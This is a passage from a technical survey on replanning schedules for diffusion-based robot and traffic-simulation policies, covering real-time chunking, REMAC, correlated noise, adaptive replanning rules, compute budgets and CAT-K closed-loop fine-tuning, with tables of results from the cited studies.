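In a simulator without delay, RTC would not freeze any steps, but it would still pull the new plan toward the previous one where they overlap. With the junction's F = 80 and k = 10, the weight on the very next step would be 0.96, almost as strong as freezing it. This would keep a car on its chosen side of the traffic island, but it would also resist sudden braking. The simulator would at least have to remove the pull on the predicted path of the car under test.

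### How real-time chunking performed

The simulated tests used 12 tasks, including throwing, catching and balancing, in a two-dimensional physics simulator called Kinetix. The policies control forces, so a robot can't hold its position while it waits for a plan. Black, Galliker and Levine trained six expert policies per task and switched between them from one run to the next, so that the data would include several ways of doing each task. They also added random noise to the actions, which made corrections necessary.

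The learned policies planned eight actions ahead. The researchers tested delays of 0 to 4 steps, with 2,048 rollouts for each result. They compared RTC with averaging, with naive switching (jumping to each new plan and ignoring the old one), and with bidirectional decoding, which samples many plans and picks one that fits the old plan. RTC succeeded most often, and its lead over bidirectional decoding grew with the delay, even though that method sampled 64 plans each time. Tying only the first d actions worked somewhat less well than the gradual pull, particularly at short delays.

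With a delay of one step, RTC and bidirectional decoding succeeded more often each time the execution interval was shortened. Methods that did not choose or shape new plans to fit the old one did not improve steadily. Inconsistent plans therefore seem to be one reason frequent replanning can hurt, and fixing them can restore the benefit that control engineers expect. But the new states in Kinetix come from simulated physics, so the result doesn't cover the drift of a traffic model that generates its own inputs.

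Real two-armed robots performed six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry. Each combination of task, method and delay had ten trials, 480 in total. RTC completed more of the work per minute than waiting or averaging at every delay, and its lead was statistically significant with 100 or 200 milliseconds added. RTC's output per minute did not fall with the added delay, while the waiting robot's fell steadily. RTC also took less time even when the waiting robot's pauses were not counted, so it made fewer mistakes as well as avoiding idle time.

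RTC's results are more mixed in later comparisons by other groups. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies*, also used π0.5. In their tests, RTC put away a set of kitchen objects in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for naive switching, but folded cloth in 18 of 30 trials, compared with 19.

### Training the model to continue a plan

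*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removes the backward passes by training the model to continue a plan it has already begun. For each training example, the method draws a random delay d. The model receives the first d recorded actions without noise and the rest with noise, and training counts only its errors on the noisy ones. The model also receives each action's noise level, much as with a rolling window. At run time, the first d actions come from the old plan.

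In Kinetix, this version did better than the original at delays of two or more steps and very slightly worse at delays of 0 and 1 steps. The two performed about equally well when a real robot built boxes and made espresso. The average delay was 108 milliseconds with the new version and 135 milliseconds with the original.

The new version ties only the first d actions to the old plan, so it loses the gradual pull. Without delay it ties none, and each plan is an independent sample. A traffic simulator could deliberately commit to a few steps of the old plan, but at 10 steps a second, committing to five would delay every reaction by half a second. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) partly restores the pull. Its training adds a stretch of softly guided actions between the fixed start and the free end, and the developer chooses how long that stretch is.

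### Smooth joins and outdated actions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* that earlier work concentrated on the jump between plans and overlooked a second fault, which is that the robot carries out actions chosen for an earlier observation while the model computes. If a cup has slipped since that observation, the new plan may continue the old movement smoothly and still begin with actions that no longer suit the cup's position.

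The paper's method, REMAC, trains the model so that the rest of the plan makes up for this. It adds weights to a pretrained model, equal to at most 1.5% of the model's size. As in the training-time version of RTC, each example has a random delay, and training ignores errors on actions before the delay ends. The training input also shifts gradually from recorded actions to the model's own predictions, so that the model learns to correct its mistakes. At run time, sampling starts from the remainder of the old plan, and the actions the robot will carry out during the delay stay fixed.

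Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested REMAC on the same 12 Kinetix tasks, averaging over several execution intervals for each delay. The table gives success rates, and the second, third and fourth rows each add one component.

| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 0.828 | 0.702 | 0.639 | 0.525 | 0.451 |
| Errors counted only after the delay | 0.863 | 0.825 | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.636 |
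| Training on own predictions | 0.848 | 0.837 | 0.805 | 0.762 | 0.710 |
| Full REMAC | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.817 | 0.779 |
| REMAC with RTC | 0.888 | 0.879 | 0.864 | 0.826 | 0.791 |

Adding the extra weights without the new training gave no improvement. Once REMAC had adapted the model, RTC gave no further improvement at delays of 0 and 1 and little at longer delays.

The last component is meant to train the correction that REMAC adds to the original model's prediction to equal that model's error. But the original prediction cancels out of the published formula, so adding this component just counts the previous loss twice. The rise from 0.710 to 0.779 at d = 4 therefore needs another explanation, such as the larger total loss or chance differences between training runs.

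The real-robot tests used a single arm to pick up and place objects, with 30 trials per method on each task. Each score is the average share of the task completed.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for each plan | 0.805 | 0.718 | 0.670 |
| Naive switching | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.460 |
| Averaging | 0.825 | 0.868 | 0.717 |
| RTC | 0.823 | 0.848 | 0.753 |
| REMAC | 0.903 | 0.943 | 0.812 |

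Here averaging worked about as well as RTC. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added up to 150 milliseconds of delay on the hard task, RTC performed much worse. Black, Galliker and Levine saw no decline with 200 milliseconds. The two groups used different robots, tasks and control rates (15 versus 50 actions a second), and each was testing its own method against others. RTC's tolerance of delay may therefore depend on the set-up.

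REMAC still sends the outdated actions to the robot and compensates only in the later ones. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) instead adjusts each action to the newest observation just before the robot carries it out. In Kinetix with a delay of four steps, this method's success rate was nearly 35% higher than that of naive switching.

A plan still goes out of date as the cars carry it out, even in a simulator that pauses the clock for planning. If a car should have braked half a second earlier, a smooth transition to the next plan doesn't correct the delay.

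### Correlated starting noise

Two plans for nearly the same scene should usually be similar if they also start from similar noise. Wu and colleagues build on this with Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise.

They first checked whether consecutive plans have related noise in an ordinary π0.5 model. Running the model backwards from recorded movements gives the noise that would have produced them. The average cosine similarity between these noise samples was 0.774 within one recording and 0.043 between different recordings, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity was greatest between entries for the same moment, so old noise has to be shifted forward by the number of steps the robot has carried out.

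The method therefore keeps one long noise sequence G that runs through the whole rollout, and mixes it with a private sequence U for each plan. The noise for step h of a plan that starts at time T is

z = √γ × G(T + h) + √(1 − γ) × U(h).

γ sets how much noise the two plans share, and ρ is the correlation between consecutive noise values within each plan. If the robot has moved on by Δ steps, the noise at step h of the new plan and step j of the old one has correlation γρ^|Δ + h − j|, which is highest when the two steps refer to the same moment.

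Each noise value still has the usual distribution on its own, but neighbouring values in a plan are now related, so the model must train with this kind of noise. The model also receives the previous noise as an input, and the first d actions stay fixed, as in the training-time version of RTC.

On a simulated task with several routes around a set of obstacles, the model switched routes in 3.2% of successive pairs of plans, compared with 4.0% for a model with independent noise. It succeeded in 79.0% of 480 runs, while the other model succeeded in 73.1% of 480. This comparison comes closer than the traffic studies to measuring the harm from random redraws. It suggests that the harm is modest, although the extra training input may explain part of the difference.

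The average success rate in Kinetix was 88.6%. On one swimming task, shared noise between plans raised success from 46.6% to 76.9%, and the remaining components raised it to 79.3%. On real robots, the method succeeded in 18 of 20 trials at putting objects away and 29 of 30 at folding cloth. VLASH, which instead gives the model a forecast of the robot's state at the moment the new plan takes effect, succeeded in 17 and 28 of those trials, respectively. These are too few trials to distinguish the two methods' success rates.

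A simpler version might suit a traffic simulator. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0, the old noise moves forward with the cars, and fresh noise fills the far end. Each plan would start from ordinary independent noise, so the model might not need retraining. A sampler that adds new noise at every denoising step would have to reuse that noise too.

### Reuse-then-refine

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space*, fix the mismatch between successive plans after the new plan is finished. Their robots carry out 60 actions a second, so even small jumps between actions cause jerks and stalls. The policy predicts a compressed code of 12 steps, which a decoder expands into 48 actions. The decoder is part of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct movements.

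When a new plan arrives, its first actions are already out of date. The program replaces them with the actions the robot carried out during the delay, then passes the combined sequence through the autoencoder once. Because the autoencoder learned from continuous human movements, it tends to smooth out the jump between the executed actions and the rest of the new plan. This takes about 2 milliseconds.

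With π0.5, the method reduced the average gap between plans from 6.8 to 4.1 millimetres. Applying RTC to the same compressed codes widened it to 8.5. The results on real robots, with 50 trials per task, were:

| | Cucumber peeling, success | Cucumber peeling, jerk | Whiteboard writing, jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 72% | 4.12 | 4.98 |
| Ordinary policy with RTC | 74% | 4.70 | 3.18 |
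| Compressed policy | 68% | 3.61 | 3.90 |
| Compressed policy with reuse-then-refine | 80% | 1.60 | 1.75 |

All four always succeeded at writing. In a test on recorded movements, the smoothing slightly reduced accuracy, raising the error along one axis from 0.48 to 0.62 millimetres.

The autoencoder joins successive plans even when they involve different manoeuvres. If the old plan passes a traffic island on the left and the new one on the right, the car may swerve smoothly from one side to the other. Reuse-then-refine addresses jerks, which matter for a robot's motors, more than the changes of manoeuvre that affect the realism of traffic.

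### Costs and benefits

In the table, "extra evaluations" means the network runs each plan needs beyond those for a fresh sample. None of these robot experiments measures reactivity on its own, as the slowed-car test does, so the last column is inferred from how each method works.

| Method | Extra evaluations | Retraining | Consistency gained | Reactivity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-noising | Fewer than a fresh sample | No | High with little noise | High with little noise |
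| Averaging | None, but plans must overlap | No | Smooth, but can mix manoeuvres | New plan has only a share of the weight |
| RTC | None, but a backward pass per denoising step | No | Fixed start and gradual pull | During the delay, and partly beyond it |
| Training-time RTC | None | Yes | Fixed start only, none at d = 0 | During the delay |
| REMAC | None | Small added weights | Fixed start, with later actions compensating | During the delay |
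| Correlated noise | None | Yes | Fewer changes of manoeuvre | During the delay, possibly more |
| Reuse-then-refine | None, about 2 ms for the autoencoder | Needs a compressed policy | Smooth joins, manoeuvre can still change | Slight, near the join |

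## Choosing a replanning interval within a compute budget

Anyone who runs a traffic model with full replanning has to choose the execution interval k and the number of denoising steps N. Both affect how much compute a run uses, because it needs ⌈T/k⌉ plans of N evaluations each. A short calculation rules out most combinations before the simulator runs.

### From a reaction time to a shortlist

The tester first decides how slowly a simulated car may react. With full replanning, a car can't respond to an event until the next plan, which may be k steps away. The recordings already contain human reaction times, so even a new plan may keep the car rolling for a moment before it brakes, and the wait for that plan adds to the delay.

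Suppose two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard. The rear car stops in time if the gap between them, measured in seconds of travel, is longer than its total delay. If the test scenes contain gaps as short as 1.5 seconds, and the plans include a human delay of 1 second, replanning can add at most 0.5 seconds of delay, so at 10 steps a second k can be no more than 5.

The next number is the budget. A test with 500 scenes and 32 rollouts of each has 16,000 rollouts, so 100 evaluations per rollout make 1.6 million. At 18 milliseconds each, one after another, they would take about eight hours. With T = 80, that budget allows the following combinations:

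| k | Plans per run | Largest N | Evaluations | Within the reaction limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 80 | Yes |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 80 | Yes |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 100 | Yes |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 96 | Yes |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 96 | No |
| 20 | 4 | 25 | 100 | No |

Amortised reuse also belongs on the list if the model's training allows it. It uses 96 evaluations when the first plan takes 16 denoising steps.

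The tester then runs every listed combination on the same scenes with the same random seeds. Using the same scenes matters because success rates can differ substantially between sets of tasks. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* reports that one trained model on one schedule solved 38 of 64 tasks in one set and 28 of 64 in another, a larger difference than any it found between neighbouring replanning intervals with its learned models. Matching seeds helps less because runs with different schedules soon diverge, so each scene still needs several rollouts.

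Each combination needs one score for accuracy and another for reactivity, which could come from a test such as the slowed-car test that Liu and colleagues used. It is safer to drop every combination that fails the reactivity limit and take the most accurate of the rest than to add the two scores, because in a sum high accuracy could make up for braking too late. The winner of a sweep usually leads partly by luck, so its final score should come from new scenes.

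### When amortised reuse is worth it

Full replanning with N = 16 and k = 20 uses 64 evaluations, a third fewer than the 96 for amortised reuse. But a sampler that needs only two denoising steps uses 160 evaluations if it replans at every step, two-thirds more than amortised reuse. The table gives the shortest interval at which full replanning uses no more evaluations than amortised reuse.

| Denoising steps per plan (N) | Shortest k | Evaluations |
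|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |
| 16 | 14 | 96 |
| 25 | 27 | 75 |

In a long run, the first plan adds little to the average compute per step. Full replanning then takes N/k evaluations per simulated step and amortised reuse takes one, so the two use the same amount of compute when k = N.

Amortised reuse therefore saves computation when the test needs an interval well below the number of denoising steps that the model needs. With k = 5 and N = 16, full replanning needs 256 evaluations and amortised reuse needs 96. If the same model works well with five denoising steps, full replanning needs only 80, so amortised reuse no longer saves anything. It may still be the better choice when both need the same number of evaluations, if fresh plans make the cars switch between manoeuvres. But running the network every tenth of a second doesn't guarantee that the cars react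 that quickly, because the old plan slows their reactions. The tester has to measure their reactions, as with any other combination.

### What fewer denoising steps cost in quality

Phoolari and colleagues varied N on 500 recorded scenes, with a model that controls up to 64 road users and replans at every step. Before each plan, a separate network proposes six futures for every road user, and sampling starts from noise centred on their average. A second version uses no proposals and starts sampling from ordinary noise. In the table, "mismatch" is the difference between the generated and recorded distributions of acceleration and jerk. Lower is better in every column.

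| Version | N | Time per plan (ms) | Collisions | Off-road | Mismatch | Distance from recording (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With proposals | 5 | 91 | 4.83% | 3.27% | 0.46 | 1.68 |
| With proposals | 10 | 231 | 5.07% | 3.52% | 0.47 | 1.73 |
| With proposals | 25 | 411 | 5.61% | 3.94% | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| Without proposals | 5 | 95 | 5.21% | 4.00% | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| Without proposals | 10 | 238 | 5.10% | 3.80% | 0.49 | 1.80 |
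| Without proposals | 25 | 419 | 5.02% | 3.70% | 0.48 | 1.74 |

Without proposals, cutting N from 25 to 5 made the traffic slightly worse. The off-road rate rose by 0.3 percentage points and the distance from the recording by 5%. The collision rate rose by 0.19 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.30 between random seeds. A baseline that picked from the proposals without a diffusion model had a collision rate of 7.30%, so using a diffusion model mattered much more than the number of denoising steps.

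With proposals, fewer steps improved every measure, even though extra steps normally bring samples closer to what the model has learned. Phoolari and colleagues suggest that more steps make the samples more variable. If so, cars with five-step plans may crash less because they stay close to the average proposal, but the traffic would also be less varied. The experiment has no separate measure of variety, so a tester who lowers N should add one.

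These results apply to k = 1. With k = 20, the simulator uses two seconds of each plan, so flaws later in the plan start to matter. Even if generating each plan takes five steps, replanning at every step of an 80-step run still requires 400 evaluations, about four times as many as amortised reuse.

### Planning more often or searching harder

*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, a simulation study from November 2026, separates the benefit of planning more often from the benefit of the extra search this involves. In each task, a disc pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal position. A run succeeds if the block covers more than 95% of the goal area at some point within 35 steps.

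The controller plans with a learned dynamics model rather than a generative policy. The model is made up of three networks that predict how the disc and the block will move after a given action. For each plan, the controller tries 32 sequences of six actions in the model, takes the five best and samples a second round of 32 around them. It then carries out the first k actions of the best sequence. The controller attempted the same 64 tasks with each of ten versions of the model, trained with different seeds.

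| k | Tasks solved out of 64 (average) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33.7 |
| 2 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 16.8 |
| 6 | 12.9 |

Replanning at every step solved 16.9 more tasks than replanning at every fourth step (95% confidence interval 11.6 to 22.2) and did better with all ten models, but it used about four times the computation. The study therefore gave larger plans to the schedules that replanned less often, so that every schedule used about the same computation per step. One unit of computation is one network predicting one step of one candidate sequence.

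| k | 576 units per step | 1,152 units | 2,304 units, spent on more candidates | 2,304 units, as 4 rounds of 64 candidates | 2,304 units, as 8 rounds of 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 25.5 | 33.7 | – | – |
| 2 | 16.2 | 29.4 | 26.9 | – | – |
| 4 | 16.8 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 31.4 | 34.2 |

The four-step schedule stayed 10.2 tasks behind with extra candidates, but extra search rounds closed the gap, with 34.2 tasks solved against 33.7. Each round starts from the best results of the previous one, which probably explains why extra rounds helped more than extra candidates.

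Another test replaced the learned model with the simulator, so the controller's predictions were exact. It solved 60 tasks when it replanned at every step and 42 when it replanned at every fourth. This drop of 18 is about as large as the drop with the learned model, even though there were no prediction errors to correct. Frequent replanning must therefore have helped for other reasons, such as the extra search and a planning horizon that kept moving forward with the block.

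The comparison with eight search rounds was post hoc, since the study's written plan included the eight-round schedule but not this comparison. The 95% range for the difference runs from 5.5 tasks in favour of replanning at every step to 6.7 in favour of the eight-round schedule, so one may still be better than the other. The study also didn't test eight rounds with replanning at every step, which might have done better than either.

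Plans that used the same amount of computation could take different amounts of time. An ordinary plan took 19 milliseconds, a plan with 128 candidates took 27, and a plan with eight rounds took 77. Candidates can run in parallel, but rounds have to run one after another, as denoising steps do.

Extra denoising steps cannot replace extra search rounds, because they refine one sample, whereas a search compares many and keeps the best. A tester with a generative model can still use the study's method and compare intervals at equal total computation as well as at equal N. The best interval may change with the budget. When every plan in the pushing tasks had two search rounds, k = 4 had the highest average at the lowest budget, k = 2 at the middle one and k = 1 at the highest, although the differences at the two lower budgets could be due to chance.

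More frequent replanning did little to make up for a poor model. On a table slightly more slippery than the one used in training, the learned controller that replanned at every step solved 23.0 tasks, down from 33.7 on the training table, while the controller with exact predictions still solved 55. On an even more slippery table, where the block slid about five times as far after each push as in training, the learned controller solved 5.0 tasks and the controller with exact predictions solved 45. When the learned controller replanned every fourth step on that table, it solved 2.6 tasks, so replanning at every step gained it only 2.4.

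### Rules that decide when to replan

A planner that replans at a fixed interval uses as much computation on an empty road as at a crowded junction. Under an adaptive rule, it keeps following its plan until some signal suggests that the plan is out of date.

Zhou and colleagues, who also developed the partial re-noising described earlier, estimate the current plan's likelihood under the model at each step and replan when it falls below a threshold. A diffusion model doesn't output this likelihood, so each check needs extra runs of the network. Even one run per check would add 80 evaluations to the junction example, as many as amortised reuse needs after its first plan.

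Other rules sample several plans, or run several networks, and follow the plan only as far as the outputs agree. In traffic, the outputs may disagree because the model is uncertain about what to do, or because it has correctly learned that drivers behave differently, for example that half of them pass a traffic island on the left.

Drawing many plans also takes a lot of computation. In *ChunkTrust* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested a version of Adaptive Action Chunking, a rule that draws 20 plans each time and stops where they become too varied. It sampled about 3,600 plans per run and took 21 seconds of computation. With N = 16, one such decision would require 320 evaluations of a traffic model, though the 20 plans can run in parallel.

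Park, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention*, replan more often when the right action depends strongly on what the robot sees. They define sensitivity A as the average squared gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation. After τ seconds without a new observation, they assume, the robot's information is off by a random amount with standard deviation ετ^γ. The log-probability of the planned action then falls by about

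½ × A × ε²τ^(2γ).

For a fixed number of plans per run, the total fall is smallest when the replanning rate is proportional to A^(1/(2γ + 1)). For example, with γ = 1, the interval should halve when the sensitivity A is eight times as high.

Two extra networks estimate A from the demonstrations, and a third learns to forecast it for each step of a new plan. The robot adds up the forecasts, raised to the same power, and replans when the sum passes a threshold. At the same average interval as a fixed schedule, this rule increased success at hanging up a tool from 61% to 75% with camera images. On the easiest task, lifting a cube, both schedules succeeded 99% of the time. When a real robot had to pick up a cube moving along a rail, the rule succeeded in 92% of 50 trials and the fixed schedule in 42%. Matching the average interval equalises the number of plans, but it doesn't account for the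 compute used to run the forecasting network for each plan.

Sensitivity and disagreement are harder to use when one plan covers a whole junction, because a signal from any one car triggers a new plan for all the cars. If each of 30 cars triggers replanning in 5% of steps, independently of the others, the planner has to replan the scene in 79% of steps.

### Two rules and their full cost

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Replan?*, trained a small network to decide when a robot should stop following its plan. Their method, the Bernoulli-continuation policy (BCP), leaves the robot's model unchanged. The model plans 50 actions, or one second of movement, and BCP chooses how many to carry out, from 15 to 50 in steps of five. For each length except the last, it outputs a probability p of continuing to the next. The probability of stopping at the third length, for instance, is p₁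 × p₂ × (1 − p₃). Neighbouring lengths therefore share most of their decisions, just as they share most of their actions.

Nobody can label the right moment to stop, so Xu and colleagues trained BCP with reinforcement learning. The reward is 0 for a failed run and about 1 for a successful one, with a bonus if the successful run needed fewer plans than a run with the fixed 50-step interval and a smaller penalty if it needed more. Without the bonus and penalty, BCP learned to stop too early and wasted computation.

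Huang and colleagues use signals the robot's model already produces. Their basic rule, which needs no training, scores plan lengths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A length scores well if the fast fluctuations in the planned movement stay steady during denoising and the plan continues the robot's recent movement at an even speed. The rule also keeps a record of which lengths have scored well during the run.

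Both teams tested their methods on the same 50 simulated tasks but used different robot models and scene settings, so results are comparable only within each column.

| | BCP | ChunkTrust, basic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Success, fixed 50-step interval | 89.88% | 56.70% |
| Success, adaptive | 93.94% | 63.50% |
| Plans per run, fixed | 5.38 | 8.00 |
| Plans per run, adaptive | 5.61 | 14.50 |
| Planning time per run, fixed | 5.05 s | 0.97 s |
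| Planning time per run, adaptive | 5.28 s | 1.55 s |

BCP itself adds 2 milliseconds to a plan that takes 938. Xu and colleagues report that the whole run fell from 10.43 to 10.24 seconds because the robot needed fewer movements to finish. A traffic rollout has a fixed length, so it would have the 5% increase in planning time without that saving. Training BCP also took 300 rounds of reinforcement learning on eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards, with 256 simulations running in parallel.

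ChunkTrust's basic rule also takes little compute to apply. In a separate test on four of the tasks, it added 0.7% to the time per plan with five candidate lengths and 3.6% with fifty. The larger overhead came from making 81% more plans, which raised planning time by 60%.

Huang and colleagues also trained a network to suggest plan lengths. Adding its output to the basic rule raised success on two tasks from 40.00% to 42.75%. In separate timing runs on the same tasks, it raised planning time from 3.3 to 19.9 seconds per run. They attribute the added time to their implementation, so a better one might be faster.

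### Did the timing help?

ChunkTrust's gain over the fixed 50-step interval could come from good timing or from planning more often. Huang and colleagues' comparison with a shorter fixed interval suggests that frequency explains much of the gain. With an older robot model on four tasks, replanning every 20 steps succeeded in 19 of 128 runs, and ChunkTrust succeeded in 20. ChunkTrust used a fifth fewer plans, though Huang and colleagues had chosen the 20-step interval after looking at earlier results.

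*Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* has two controls for this problem. One replans at random moments, with the probability tuned to match the adaptive rule's number of plans per step. The other records when the adaptive rule replanned in each task, then runs every task with the schedule from a different task. This keeps the number and timing of the plans, but the schedule can't respond to what happens in the new task.

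The study tested four rules for when to replan: when the block or disc departed from the predicted positions, when the three networks disagreed, when the model predicted that contact would begin or end, and when contact had changed since the last plan. It tested several thresholds for the first three rules, for a total of 13 settings.

At the thresholds chosen in advance, none of the rules solved clearly more tasks than random timing, but four of the other settings did. With its middle threshold, the rule that replans on departures from the prediction solved an average of 27.1 tasks, compared with 22.2 for random timing. Schedules borrowed from the same rule's runs on other tasks also solved 27.1. No rule was clearly ahead of its borrowed schedules in any of the 13 settings, and the confidence ranges rule out an advantage of more than 3.8 tasks.

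This is probably because the rules replanned more often near the start of a run, when most tasks are solved. Of the 33.7 tasks solved by replanning at every step, 27.4 were solved by step 10. A simple schedule that replans often at first and less often later might have done as well, but the study didn't test one.

None of the three robot papers reports testing schedules borrowed from other runs. Park and colleagues matched the average interval, so replanning frequency can't explain their gains. A fixed timetable might explain them if the robot reaches for the object at about the same time in every run. Xu and colleagues found that a fixed interval of 20 was no better than one of 50, so frequency probably doesn't explain BCP's gain either, but the way its schedules space out replanning might.

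Xu and colleagues also argue that the timing of replanning matters, citing an experiment in which the robot replanned every 50 steps but cut its first plan short at one of 50 different points. Averaged across tasks, the success rate was 93.65% with each task's best cutoff and 82.50% with its worst. Much of this gap could be luck. They list 100 evaluation environments, and if each cutoff had 100 independent runs, chance alone would separate the best and worst of 50 equally good cutoffs by roughly ten percentage points.

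Timing can still matter in other systems. The pushing study cites work by Bøhn and colleagues on a simulated cart with a pendulum, where replacing a learned replanning rule with a fixed interval raised the control cost by 35% for the same amount of computation. The pushing tasks also suited borrowed schedules unusually well, because the tasks were all similar and nothing disturbed the block. Traffic tests are less predictable, and a car may brake for a cyclist at different times in different scenes.

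A traffic simulator can also decide when to replan by checking how far the car under test is from its predicted position, which takes no evaluations. Simulated cars follow the plan exactly, so only the car under test can depart from the model's prediction. The simulator could replan every 20 steps, and also whenever that car is more than half a metre from its predicted position. With N = 16, the regular plans use 64 evaluations, and two extra plans bring the total to 96, the same as amortised reuse.

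The threshold also adds a delay. If the tested car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it takes about 0.4 seconds to fall half a metre behind the prediction, which uses up most of the half-second limit from the start of this section. A threshold of 1 metre per second below the predicted speed would be crossed sooner, after 0.17 seconds. To show that the trigger itself helps, the tester would rerun each scene with the replanning times from another scene and check that the simulated cars react worse.

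## Reducing drift through training and fresh observations

A replanning schedule determines how often a traffic model predicts from its own output, but it doesn't make those predictions better. If no schedule produces acceptable traffic, developers can train the model to handle imperfect positions, or start its predictions from recorded states instead of generated ones.

### Adding noise to the history

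Noise augmentation is the easiest remedy. During training, the developer adds random noise to the past positions the model receives, but not to the future positions it has to predict. The model learns to predict sensible motion for cars that start slightly out of place.

Liu and colleagues trained their rolling diffusion model with noise added to the ten past positions of each road user. They chose the noise level at random for each training example, from almost none to very heavy. The network had to reconstruct the clean past as well as predict the future, which they found essential. They also added a little noise to the past positions at run time.

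The augmentation cut the simulated traffic's average distance from the recording by 29%, from 0.930 to 0.663 metres, and its distance at the end of the run from 2.197 to 1.579 metres. Liu and colleagues explain that noise also stops the model from relying too much on past movement and ignoring the map and the other cars.

Adding noise during training requires no extra runs of the network. Training on the model's real mistakes would require sampling the inputs from the model, and each sample takes many evaluations. Liu and colleagues preferred noise partly because earlier work on high-resolution image generation had found that the two approaches worked about equally well. That finding may not apply to traffic models, because they reuse their output dozens of times in a rollout, while those image generators pass theirs on only a few times.

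Random noise also differs from drift. If ten past positions each contain an independent error of 20 cm, their average is off by only about 6 cm, so the model can work out roughly where the car was. If the car has drifted 20 cm to the left and stayed there, all ten positions contain the same error, so averaging doesn't reveal it. This may be one reason the full-replanning model still drifted at 10 Hz after training with noise.

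The rolling model used a noise augmentation ratio of 0.5, but ratios above 0.2 made the full-replanning and next-step models worse. Liu and colleagues don't say why, but heavy noise may teach a model to discount recent movement, which is often the only sign of which manoeuvre a car has begun.

### When the recording stops being the right answer

A more direct approach is to train the model on its own output, which is what it will see at run time. Samy Bengio and colleagues introduced an early version, scheduled sampling, in 2015 for networks that generate text one word at a time. Early in training, the network predicts each word from the words before it in the training text. As training continues, more of those earlier words are replaced with words the network generated itself. The correct answer is always the next word in the training text, whatever the network generated before.

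For traffic, this means running the model from a recorded start and training it to reach the next recorded position from wherever the simulated car has ended up. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea to Data as Demonstrator, another method from 2015. Unlike DAgger, this training doesn't need an expert, as long as the simulated car stays near the recorded one.

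Suppose, however, that the recorded driver turned left and the simulated car goes straight on, as half the drivers in that lane do. Two seconds later, the cars are 20 metres apart on different roads. Going straight was a valid choice, but the training target is now on the other road, and the simulated car would have to swerve left across the kerb to get as close to it as possible. Training on such examples teaches the model to drive badly. The further a rollout runs, the more of its targets are wrong in this way.

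### Rollouts that stay close to the recording

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of these bad targets by choosing which rollouts to train on. Their traffic model picks each road user's next movement from a list of 2,048 possible half-second movements, or tokens, and assigns a probability to each. Their method, CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K), works as follows:

1. Train the model on recordings in the ordinary way.
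2. Start a rollout from a recorded scene. For each road user, take the K movements that the model considers most probable.
3. Carry out whichever of the K ends closest to the recorded next position, and repeat until the end of the scene.
4. At each state reached, set as the target the movement, out of all 2,048, that ends closest to the recorded next position.
5. Train the model to give that target a high probability.

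If the model gives going straight a probability of 60% and a left turn 30%, but the recorded driver turned left, the rollout turns left too. The rollout still contains the model's own small errors, and the recording still shows how to correct them. With K = 1, the rollout always follows the model's most likely movement. With K = 2,048, it follows the recording as closely as the list of movements allows, which is ordinary behaviour cloning.

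Zhang and colleagues trained copies of the same model in different ways for five more epochs (passes through the data), then evaluated them on 880 scenes using the Waymo competition's realism score.

| Further training | Realism |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More ordinary training | 0.7590 |
| Random noise in the recorded movements | 0.7562 |
| Rollouts of the most probable movement | 0.6361 |
| Rollouts drawn from the 5 most probable movements | 0.6478 |
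| The same, without rollouts that strayed too far | 0.6860 |
| CAT-K, K = 5 | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K, K = 32 | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K, K = 64 | 0.7602 |

Training on unrestricted rollouts gave much worse results than not training on rollouts at all, which shows how serious the target problem is for traffic. Noise didn't help Zhang and colleagues' model, although it had helped Liu and colleagues' model a great deal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise applied without regard to the model produces many states the model would never reach. Their model also moves cars half a second at a time, so it feeds its output back only 16 times in 8 seconds and has less drift to correct.

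CAT-K fine-tuning has a real but small benefit. On the competition's test set, the fine-tuned model, with 7 million parameters, scored 0.7702, while a 102-million-parameter model from the same family scored 0.7614. The published 7-million-parameter version had scored 0.7591. Before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues raised that to 0.7671 with better settings and a new list of movements, so the fine-tuning contributed 0.0031 of the total gain of 0.0111.

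Fine-tuning took 25 hours on eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards, after 32 hours of ordinary training. Fine-tuning a diffusion model would take more computation, because each 8-second training rollout takes 16 runs of this network but would take 256 runs of a diffusion model with N = 16, replanning at the same interval.

CAT-K can keep a rollout close to the recording only if the recorded manoeuvre is among the model's K most probable movements, so ordinary training has to come first. CAT-K also trains the model only on states near the recordings. If an outside driving system forces the simulated cars into a situation that no recording resembles, the model still hasn't been trained for it.

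### Continuous policies

The method also works without a fixed list of movements. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy for a single car that outputs 16 candidate changes of position and heading. Each candidate is the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and has its own probability. The training rollout takes the K most probable candidates and follows the one closest to the recording.

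| | Collision rate | Off-road rate | Average distance from recording (m) |
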